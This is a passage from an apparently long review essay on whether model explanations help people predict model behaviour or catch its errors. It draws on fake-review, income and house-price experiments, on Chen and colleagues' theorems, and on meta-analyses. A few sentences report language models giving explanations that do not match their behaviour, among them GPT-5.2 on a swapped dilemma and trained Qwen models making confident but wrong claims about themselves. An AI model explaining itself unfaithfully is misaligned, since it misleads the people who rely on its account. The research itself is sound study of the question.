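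Yet on ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's two weights didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had just accepted the model's price. The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country gave similar results.

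Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment they added a message pointing out the odd layout, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. This fits their explanation and suggests that people could use what they knew about apartments once the message drew their attention to the layout. On a task where people have no such knowledge, a message that an input is unusual might make them more cautious, but they wouldn't know which way to correct the model.

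### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary language, and recent studies have tested whether those explanations help anyone predict the models' behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on seven sets of records. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave a company. A second model, the predictor, saw one case with the first model's answer, then predicted the first model's answer on another real case that differed in at most two features. It made these predictions both with and without the first model's explanation.

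Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model explained, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent would be a normalised gain of one third, because it closes a third of the gap to 100 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

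The explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them, but perhaps not much. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models and from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models. So most of the benefit came from having any capable model's reasons for the answer. A predictor could use such reasons to work out how a sensible judge would treat the next case, and would do well as long as the model it was predicting also behaved sensibly.

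Another recent test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from the explanations of two Qwen models. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and these were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed.

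Some outputs are hard to predict because they depend on knowledge that the explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A person predicting its answer knows that it will compare weights, but also needs to know what weight it will use for the dollar bill. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions, perhaps for a similar reason. The paper suggests that this kind of test may suit tasks based on skill better than tasks based on knowledge. If a person does worse than the model because she knows less, an explanation of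 the model's method may do little to help her predict its answers.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well they can be predicted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 78 per cent instead of 100. The actual gain was 36 per cent, so randomness accounted for only part of the shortfall.

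Mayne and colleagues did not test human predictors, but Hong and Roth (2026) did, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general knowledge question and predicted its answer to an altered question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and their average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In such a small study, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence is worrying. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case of a persuasive detail leading people away from a correct prediction.

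### Language models in place of human predictors

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. The explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These averages are not directly comparable with the volunteers' two-point gain, because they cover more questions and include explanations from three models instead of one. But on the questions the volunteers answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Anyone who had used the language models in place of people would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

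Researchers have good reason to want language models to stand in for human participants, since experiments with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) make a more modest case for such stand-ins in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They gave 14 language models versions of five published experiments and tested only whether the models ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three of the five experiments compared just three conditions, so in those a random ordering would match the human one a sixth of the time.

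Kenny and colleagues compare a stand-in to a badly calibrated thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if its error is about the same in both. Likewise, a language model's estimates of how much each explanation helps people can be wrong and still rank the explanations correctly, provided the errors are similar in size. This assumption is least plausible when the language model can do the task and the people can't. For example, a layperson needs some anatomy explained to understand a highlighted patch on the prostate scan. That text would add little for a language model already trained on the anatomy, so the model could rank explanations with and without the text equally.

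Another problem is that a stand-in nearly as accurate at the task as the model it is predicting will get most predictions right without an explanation, so its score is little evidence of what a traveller or a patient would understand. Kenny and colleagues met a version of this problem in one experiment on text. The language models did so well without explanations that adding them could help little, and the researchers moved the results to an appendix.

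They dealt with another case by changing the task. The original experiment had taught people to estimate blood alcohol content, using a formula that language models had probably seen in training. Kenny and colleagues replaced this task with one that used invented data, whose features had names like x1 and x2. This keeps the language model from knowing the answers, but it also leaves the model with no prior beliefs about the features. People, by contrast, come to a question about alcohol with beliefs about body weight and strong drinks, some of them mistaken, and those beliefs affect how they read an explanation.

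A better stand-in would fail at the task about as often as the intended users, and on the same inputs. Researchers could check this by giving the task to both without explanations and comparing their answers on each input. People and language models might fail about equally often at spotting product reviews written by language models, since Meng and colleagues found that neither could reliably tell these from real ones. But equal accuracy would not be enough if the two were fooled by different reviews.

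## Why an explanation alone may not show whether a prediction is wrong

Someone who uses a model to make decisions can see its output and has to decide whether to accept it. Lai and colleagues describe the usual hope that people who can examine the logic behind a prediction will notice when it is unfair, nonsensical or unreliable. This seems likely, since a bad reason can be easier to spot than a bad answer, but in 2020 they knew of no experiment in which explanations had raised people's accuracy by more than greater trust in a better model could account for. If a model is 87 per cent accurate and people are close to guessing, anything that gets them to copy it more often will raise their scores, even if they can't tell its correct outputs from its errors.

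Chen and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of explanation can't show someone who knows nothing about the task whether a prediction is right. They imagine an alien who has to sort articles by topic but can't read any human language. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols pushes the model towards "sports", but it still doesn't know what makes an article a sports article, so it can't tell whether the label is right. Suppose the model also labels a report on a retired basketball player's bankruptcy "sports", with the same word highlighted. A human reader would see the mistake, but the two explanations would look equally good to the alien.

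### The premises

One of the argument's four premises is that the explanation comes only from the model function, g. The usual methods don't use the correct answer. For example, a counterfactual explanation shows the traveller a changed review that the classifier would call genuine, but not whether that review would actually be genuine.

Chen and colleagues also assume that g's prediction is already the best it can make. They reason that if the model contained information that could improve its prediction, it would have used that information. An explanation therefore can't reveal a better answer than the model's prediction.

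The person has no task intuition. Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for knowledge as well as hunches, whether right or wrong. It includes a radiologist's knowledge of where the prostate lies and a judge's belief that older defendants reoffend less. It does not include general abilities, such as telling red highlighting from green, so the alien can have those.

Finally, the person judges one new case at a time and her beliefs stay fixed, so she can't learn from earlier cases or look for contradictions between outputs.

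### The causal diagram and the "show" operator

Chen and colleagues represent these relations in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow runs from the input to the model's output through g. A line without an arrowhead links the input to the correct answer through f, because either could influence the other. For example, a guest's stay at a hotel leads to the review. Arrows run from both the output and the correct answer to the model error, z.

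The person has beliefs about what the correct answer is, what the model's output is and whether the model is wrong. In the diagram, these beliefs depend on the input and on her task intuition. Under a standard rule called d-separation, learning one quantity in the diagram gives her no further information about another if what she already knows blocks every path between them.

The diagram leaves open how her three beliefs affect each other. She might conclude that the model is wrong because she thinks she knows the answer, or she might distrust the model first and change her answer as a result. To specify some of these effects, Chen and colleagues introduce an operator, *show*, which represents giving her a piece of information. Showing her the output makes her belief about the output match it and removes every other influence on that belief. Showing her the correct answer does the same for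 her belief about the answer. They use this second operation to represent emulation tasks, where people already know the answers.

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task (she knows the answer) | She has to guess the output, and so whether it is wrong | She knows the answer, the output and whether the output is wrong |
| Discovery task (she does not know the answer) | She is unsure of all three | She knows the output but not the answer or whether the output is wrong |

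Most experiments on decisions with a model belong in the bottom right cell. If people's accuracy rises in these experiments, they may have learned when to trust the model, or they may just have taken the answer from its output. Chen and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the data which happened without further assumptions.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers cases where the output is hidden. Without an explanation, only the input connects the person's guess at the output with the output itself. An explanation computed from g also connects her guess to g, so it can help her predict the model. This means only that help is possible for someone who uses the information rationally. Most of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested gave their students no measurable help.

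Under Theorem 2, when a person sees the model's output, an explanation derived only from the model g can't improve her understanding of the correct answer or of the model's error beyond what she learned from the output. In an emulation task, she already knows both. In a discovery task, the explanation is independent of the correct answer and the error once the input and g are given. Since the output is already g's best answer and she has no intuition of her own, she can do no better than follow it.

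A corollary is that complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without assumptions about people's intuitions. If the alien always copies the model, the two together are only as accurate as the model alone. The corollary does not rule out complementary performance when people have relevant intuitions. Almost everyone who reads hotel reviews has some idea of what a hotel stay is like, so an explanation might help them.

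The independence in the proof also can't be the whole reason an explanation is useless to the alien. In the same diagram, the model's output is independent of the correct answer given the input and g, yet the output is useful to someone who can't work out the answer from the input. If each input has one correct answer, this independence is trivial, because fixing the input fixes the answer.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* makes this clearer by considering an ideal decision-maker. This person knows how often each combination of input, output and explanation goes with each correct answer, and always makes the best decision on that basis. Let R be her average score with the information in brackets. If she has everything that the model takes as input, then

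R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output) = R(input).

Someone who knows all the statistics of a task learns nothing new from a model's output or its explanation, because both are calculated from the input. People can gain from outputs and explanations only because they fail to extract everything the input contains. An explanation also adds nothing for an alien who knows none of the task's statistics.

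The paper describes how explanations could help people between these extremes. Someone who can't take in the whole input may find it easier to learn how a few highlighted features relate to the truth. Someone who understands the case but tends to choose badly may check whether the highlighted features fit her beliefs, and use this to judge how much to rely on the output. But someone with no information about how inputs or outputs relate to the truth can't judge the prediction or the explanation. She would need the explanation to include information about the truth itself, such as the probability that the output is correct.

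Such a person is even worse off than the alien. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alien should follow the model, but this is good advice only if the model does better than guessing. The alien must at least believe that the model does, and the explanation alone can't justify that belief.

### Adding measured error rates

The simplest way round Theorem 2 is to include information about the truth in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting, for example, that the classifier is 90 per cent accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. That figure contains information about f because it comes from comparing the classifier's outputs with correct answers.

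Suppose a classifier judges 100 hotel reviews. It is 90 per cent accurate on the 80 reviews of Chicago hotels and 40 per cent accurate on the 20 reviews of hotels elsewhere. A traveller who always follows it gets 72 of the Chicago reviews and 8 of the others right, for a total of 80. If she reverses its answers on the reviews of hotels elsewhere, she gets 12 of those right, for a total of 84.

To do this, she has to know that the classifier is usually wrong about the smaller group. An explanation might show her which group a review belongs to, but not how accurate the classifier is in each group. If she guessed wrong and reversed its answers on 20 reviews from the larger group instead, she could expect to get 64 right.

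She also needs enough past cases to measure the rates. If the classifier was right on 8 of 20 earlier reviews of this kind, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 per cent, so reversing its answers might make them less accurate. With 80 right out of 200, the range is about 33 to 47 per cent, and she can be fairly confident that reversing will help. On a task with more than two possible answers, she couldn't reverse the output, because ruling out one answer would still leave several others.

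If the classifier were 60 per cent accurate on the smaller group, she would do best to follow it on every review. The measured rate could still affect her decision if one kind of mistake were worse than the other. *Explanations are a Means to an End* gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. The doctor should do the biopsy if the probability of disease is higher than ε. Suppose the model predicts disease, and such predictions are right 90 per cent of the time in general but 60 per cent for patients like this one. If ε is 0.5, the doctor should do the biopsy at either rate, but if ε is 0.7, she should not do it for this patient.

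The premise that the model has given its best answer could mean two things. It could mean only that the model outputs the answer its calculation ranks highest, which is true of almost any classifier. It could also mean that nothing in the calculation identifies a group of cases where the model is usually wrong. The hotel-review classifier in the example meets the first, weaker condition, but it fails the second if its calculation reveals which hotels are outside Chicago. The alien can't exploit this failure because it doesn't know the error rates.

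A developer who knew the measured rates could build the correction into the classifier, which would then get 84 reviews right by itself, and the traveller would no longer gain anything from the rates. They are more useful when nobody has corrected the model, or when the cases have changed since its training. Lai and colleagues point out that researchers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test cases, but that people may be better at correcting a model when the test cases differ from those it learned from.

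Even a numerical score alone may provide some information about errors. The invented classifier from the first section labels a review "fake" whether the total is 4 or 0.1. If low totals go with more errors, the traveller can use an explanation that gives the total to see which labels are less reliable, although "fake" may still be the best answer in both cases. Someone has to check the labels against the truth to find out whether low totals do go with more errors.

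### What task intuition adds

People who know something about the task can check an explanation against what they know. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of judgement they can then make. The first concerns *relevance*, meaning whether the model should use a feature. If a model relied on race to predict that a defendant will reoffend, a judge might reject the prediction. The second concerns *mechanism*, meaning whether the feature should affect the answer in the way it does. If the model treated being well educated as a reason to predict reoffending, the judge might agree that education matters but think it has the opposite effect.

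These judgements help her find errors only if explanations that look wrong to her tend to come with wrong outputs. This can fail with a word like "Chicago". Chen and colleagues use it both as an example of a word that people recognise as irrelevant to whether a review is fake and as an example of a valid pattern that people find counterintuitive. On the Chicago reviews, a traveller who rejected every "fake" label based on the word would probably do worse than if she ignored the explanations and copied the classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest that a lack of useful intuition may explain why people gained so little from explanations in experiments with fake reviews.

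On a task with two possible answers, a person who overrides the model either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding raises her score only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where she does it. If she overrides the model when its explanation looks suspicious, a more accurate model is harder for her to improve on. A model that is 90 per cent accurate gives nine correct outputs for every error, so suspicious explanations must be more than nine times as frequent among its errors as among its correct outputs. For a model that is 60 per cent accurate, they need only be more than one and a half times as frequent.

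Intuition may also help people judge what a model used more than it helps them notice what the model missed. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for toxic comments on social media with help from a model that highlighted phrases. The explanations led to fewer false alarms but more missed toxic comments. The experimenters suspected that people found it easier to overrule the model when it wrongly marked a phrase as toxic than to notice a toxic phrase it had missed.

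### Agreement with predictions about income

Chen and colleagues tested how task intuition affects people's willingness to accept a model's output. They asked 242 people online to judge whether eight individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed only age and education and appeared beside a prediction, with one of those two features given as the reason. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted people's beliefs.

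One group of 136 participants saw the features' real names. The other 106 participants saw "feature A" and "feature B" with values between 0 and 1, so a master's degree appeared as 0.85. Participants agreed with the model 54.32 per cent of the time when they saw the real names and 70.64 per cent of the time when they saw the anonymous features. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions about a task tend to rely on the model.

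The choice of profiles makes this comparison hard to interpret. All eight people were either in their twenties with a master's degree or in their late forties with only a middle-school education. Four of the eight predictions were the opposite of what someone would expect if they thought education mattered more than age, so a person who ignored the model and judged by education alone would have agreed with it half the time. That is close to the 54.32 per cent that the researchers found. If more predictions had matched people's beliefs, the group that saw the real names might well have agreed with the model more often than the other group did.

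The table shows how often participants agreed with each prediction. It covers the 70 people in the named group who believed, as the researchers had assumed, that income rises with age and education and that education matters more.

| Profile | Prediction | Agreement when education was the reason | Agreement when age was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Above $50,000 | 85.71% | 74.29% |
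| Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Below $50,000 | 28.57% | 32.86% |
| Middle school, aged 46–49 | Below $50,000 | 95.71% | 92.86% |
| Middle school, aged 46–49 | Above $50,000 | 15.71% | 17.14% |

The prediction itself had by far the largest effect. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Chen and colleagues compared cases where the prediction matched people's beliefs and only the reason differed. People agreed in 127 of 140 judgements (90.71 per cent) when the reason was education, and in 117 (83.57 per cent) when it was age. The age explanation implied that a young person earned more because of her youth, or that an older person earned less because of his age. The difference was statistically significant but small, and eight of the ten extra agreements concerned the young people with master's degrees.

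The experiment doesn't test the theorems, which are about whether explanations can bring people closer to the truth. It measured how often people agreed with made-up predictions, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly validate the theorems. Every participant saw explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The results suggest that people accept a prediction more readily when the reason given fits their beliefs, but this would happen whether or not those beliefs were any guide to the model's errors. Researchers also can't take people's intuitions for granted, since only 70 of the 136 people in the named group held the ones Chen and colleagues had assumed.

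### Examples with known answers

A separate team, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), did measure accuracy in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while using a model's predictions. Half judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with the model's outputs and explanations. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the model's output and the correct answer.

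| | Alone | With LIME scores | With examples | Model on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With examples, people did better than either they or the model did alone. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to these explanations, because the correct answers to the similar cases give information about f. When the model had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had good reason to doubt its prediction for the new one. This happened 23 times. The model was wrong about the new case every time, and participants answered correctly 20 times.

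Participants also used their own knowledge. One saw that the person in a record was a truck driver, recalled that some truck drivers are well paid, and decided to ignore the model. When participants had weaker intuitions, the LIME scores could mislead them. On the income task, they switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one eight times after seeing the scores. In five of these cases, they said they weren't sure of their own judgement and deferred to the model.

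Examples may help less in ordinary use, because Chen, Liao and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the model did badly. Its usual accuracy was 80.8 per cent on incomes and 75.4 per cent on professions. With examples, participants were right on 91 per cent of the incomes that the model got right and 38 per cent of those it got wrong. For professions, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. If participants behaved the same way at the model's usual error rate, they would be right about 81 per cent of the time on incomes and 76 per cent on professions, almost the same as the model alone. The researchers describe their numerical results as exploratory. They also had no condition in which people saw the model's outputs without explanations, and participants always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

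### Learning from explanations over time

The premise that a person's beliefs stay fixed is unrealistic for anyone who uses a model regularly. In the study of professions, one participant first thought a biography belonged to a psychologist. She then noticed that it mentioned the same organisation as one of the examples, worked out that the organisation was related to teaching, and changed her answer to "teacher". Chen and colleagues allow for such learning by letting an explanation at one time affect a person's intuition at the next. They argue that someone who starts without intuition and sees only the model's outputs and explanations can't learn more about the task than g contains.

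But g may contain a lot of information. Theorem 2 compares an explanation with seeing the output, and the output won't always be available. Suppose the model that sorts articles is 90 per cent accurate on two topics, and its explanations raise the alien's accuracy at predicting the model's labels for new articles from 60 to 85 per cent. By the inequality in the previous section, the alien's predictions must then match the correct topic at least 75 per cent of the time. The alien could now sort articles fairly well without running the model, although it still couldn't tell which of the model's labels were wrong.

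To do better than the model, a person needs information from outside the model. A traveller who sees "Chicago" highlighted in many fake reviews might infer that invented reviews lack specifics, and look for missing details in reviews of hotels in other cities. The highlighting would prompt this idea, but she would also draw on what she knows about hotels and how people make up stories. The alien has no such knowledge, so someone would have to tell it the correct topics of at least some articles.

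## Experiments on decisions that people make poorly without help

People who judge whether hotel reviews are fake have some intuition about the task. Lai and Tan measured how much the fake-review classifier's labels helped them, and how much explanations helped. They recruited online workers in the United States, 80 for each kind of help. After three practice reviews, each worker judged 20 more and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. In each group, five workers judged each of the same 320 reviews.

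### What the label added and what the explanation added

Three groups saw an explanation but no label. One saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour. Another saw a heat map, with darker shading for larger weights. The third saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan did not show whether a highlighted word was evidence for "fake" or "genuine", because that would have revealed the label.

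| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| An explanation without the label | Slightly higher, but below 61.9% |
| The label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heat map | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The model alone) | 87% |

Without the label, both kinds of highlighting produced small but statistically significant gains, while showing similar reviews did not. Even these gains may have come from the practice reviews. One worker noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words afterwards.

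The label alone added 10.8 percentage points, and the heat map added another 10.6. A statement of the model's accuracy added 12.7 points without explaining anything, so the heat map's gain may not have come from the explanation it provided.

Lai and Tan also recorded how often people's answers matched the label. Suppose a person's answers match it on a share T of the reviews, and she is no more likely to agree with a correct label than with a wrong one. Her expected accuracy is then

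0.87T + 0.13(1 − T).

People with the heat map agreed with the label 78.7 per cent of the time. If they had accepted correct and wrong labels equally often, their accuracy would have been 71.2 per cent. It was 72.5 per cent, so their ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones added little more than one percentage point. These figures imply that they accepted about 79 per cent of the correct labels and 74 per cent of the wrong ones.

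Lai and Tan gave another group a heat map that highlighted random words, and these people agreed with the label 73.4 per cent of the time. People who saw only the label must have agreed with it on roughly 65 per cent of the reviews to score 61.9 per cent, so more than half of the extra agreement came from having any words highlighted at all. The real weights increased agreement further. But only the group with random highlighting and the group that knew the model's accuracy were significantly more likely to accept correct labels than wrong ones, so the explanation probably wasn't what helped people notice errors.

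Lai and Tan also told some workers, falsely, that the model was only 70, 60 or 50 per cent accurate. These workers still followed the model more than people who were given no accuracy figure, even when the figure was 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When they added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10 per cent, to roughly the level of people who saw only the label.

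### Tutorials drawn from the model

Someone who copies the model's label may learn nothing that helps with the next review. Lai and colleagues therefore tried to teach people the model's patterns beforehand, in three experiments with 480 people each. One tutorial listed rules from earlier research on the same reviews, such as that fake reviews mention husbands and business trips more often, while genuine ones describe bathrooms and locations. Other tutorials showed ten training reviews with coloured highlights, the model's label and the true answer. The researchers chose these reviews at random, to cover many important words, or to repeat important words after a gap. A final tutorial combined the rules with reviews chosen to repeat important words.

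After the tutorial, people judged 20 new reviews without help and got about 60 per cent right. People who had no tutorial got 54.6 per cent right, according to a table of earlier results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The gain of about five points closed roughly a sixth of the gap to the model's 86.3 per cent. It was statistically significant only for the tutorials that used rules or random examples, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Still, nearly three quarters of the people who took a tutorial called it useful, as did 90 per cent of those who took the combined version.

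So a little of the benefit remained once the help was gone, but Lai and colleagues tested people right after the tutorial, and people may not have remembered the patterns a week later. This uncertainty matters most for the examples that repeated important words, since teachers space out repetition mainly to help students remember for longer.

Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why people learned so little. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why the highlighted words indicated a genuine or deceptive review. Seven of them relied on memorising or matching words, and one recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A few worked out a reason. One, who had not seen the rules, judged a review deceptive because it offered nothing specific. The tutorials couldn't teach anyone when to doubt the model, because it happened to be right about all ten examples.

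In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and most people also had help while judging. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60 to about 70 per cent, and adding the predicted label, the rules and a statement of the model's accuracy did not raise it significantly further. Lai and colleagues see an advantage in showing the red and green highlights without the label, because this leaves more of the decision to the person. But the colours also hint at the label. If most of the darkest words are red, a linear model's output is probably "fake", so a reader who goes by the colours is still largely following the model's prediction.

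Among people who were shown coloured highlights, 8.1 per cent beat the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 0.4 per cent in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone, but luck is enough to explain the 8.1 per cent. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 86.3 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the person will beat the model on about 7 per cent of sets of 20 reviews.

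### Tasks where the gap is smaller

Predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime is hard for both people and models, but Lai and Tan cite an estimate that using a model's predictions in bail decisions could cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. However, Green and Chen (2019), whose work Lai and colleagues summarise, found that people who saw a risk-assessment tool's predictions still did worse than the tool and behaved in ways that could worsen bias against minority groups.

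Explanations may have little room to improve decisions on such a task. Suppose a tool is right about 65 per cent of defendants and people are right about 60 per cent. People who always copied the tool would gain five percentage points, compared with 36 for the hotel reviews. Correcting the tool's errors on the other 35 per cent could gain them more, but if many of those outcomes depend on later events, such as whether the defendant loses his job, no explanation of the tool's output could reveal those errors. A study that found no benefit from explanations here would therefore be weak evidence about their quality.

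Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had mostly given people a model that performed much better than they did. Their table of results covers tasks such as judging fake reviews, estimating house prices and predicting loan defaults. In the seven studies with figures for people alone, the model alone and the two together, help closed between 61 and 97 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the model, but people with help did not outperform the model in any of them.

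For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that need little special training. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They selected items on which the model was about as accurate as the average person, so people would gain little by blindly copying it. On all three tasks, people and the model together did better than either alone.

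People who saw explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also gave reasons for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure, but this did not help significantly either. People have intuitions about these tasks, so a lack of intuition can't be the only reason that explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

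### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

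People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments compared tasks using the same interface and the same model accuracy of 73 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the model. On photographs of birds, the figures were 81 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer over the model's.

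Results did not differ significantly between experiments that provided explanations and those that didn't, and the same was true for showing the model's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may wish to give both less attention. For explanations, that seems premature, because an average close to zero can hide benefits on some tasks and harm on others, and the analysis had too few studies to test whether the effect depends on the task. The experiments it compares also differ in many other ways.

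An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, so it excludes simple classifiers like the one for hotel reviews. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

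This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but the paper reports no similar link when the comparison is with the better of the person or the system alone. This pattern would appear if explanations mainly persuaded people to follow systems that performed better than they did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, since they made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked their work on only 30 papers at each stage.

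### Why explanations added so little

In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai and colleagues suspect that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions because people have weak intuitions about the task and because the explanations suit only some kinds of error. They add that a model may learn patterns that don't match people's intuitions, even on tasks that people do well. People may also mostly follow the model's predicted label, or the task may leave little room for improvement.

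Lai and Tan provide good evidence that people follow the label, because their experiment included groups with random highlighting and with a stated accuracy. Without those groups, the heat map would have looked like a success. Experiments can also detect whether people are just following the label by reporting their accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs, as Bansal and colleagues did. If an explanation only makes people agree with the model more, their accuracy rises on the right outputs and falls on the wrong ones.

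A lack of room for improvement is harder to establish. In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, if people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, at least one of the two would be right on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews, about 14 or 15 points above the better of the two on either task. With help, people gained nine of those points on the birds but ended up four points below the model on the reviews. The figure for the reviews somewhat overstates the room for improvement, because someone who is nearly guessing will be right about some of the reviews that the model gets wrong but can't tell which of her guesses to keep. A better way to measure the room would be to ask people how sure they are of each unaided answer, and check whether their confident answers are more often right where the model is wrong.

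An experiment has to vary both explanations and preparation to separate their effects, as Lai and colleagues did in their third experiment on hotel reviews. Participants never saw the label, and half of them took a tutorial. The highlights came from the linear model's weights, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention values, which indicate how much the network draws on each word but not which label the word supports. People did best with the linear model's highlights and worst with the attention highlights, although BERT is the more accurate model. The tutorial helped with all three types. The type of highlighting accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in people's scores and the tutorial for about 5 per cent.

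Both therefore mattered, but the comparison with attention isn't entirely fair, because the attention highlights didn't use red and green to hint at the label. The comparison between the linear model and LIME is more informative, since both used colours. It suggests that people found a simple model's patterns easier to use.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, compared two kinds of explanation on the same task. They asked 98 people without expertise in Kannada, a script used in southern India, to judge whether a model had labelled images of Kannada digits correctly. Each image came with three training images of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the training images that the model treated as most similar to the image being judged, and the other saw images typical of the predicted digit. On a scale from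 1 to 5, people who saw typical images rated the model's wrong labels as less correct (2.49 against 2.83). Both groups gave its correct labels almost the same rating (4.33 and 4.35).

Showing people the most similar training images can make a model's error harder to notice. If the model mistakes a badly written digit for a 4, the closest 4s in the training data may be badly written in the same way. Typical 4s make the mismatch easier to see. Ford and Keane rank the training images by how closely they match a typical digit, without comparing them to the image in question. The chosen images therefore show what a 4 looks like more than why the model classified this image as a 4. People can already compare shapes, so they may only need a standard to compare with. It would be harder to help a traveller spot fake reviews this way, because there is no single typical review to compare with the one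 she is reading.

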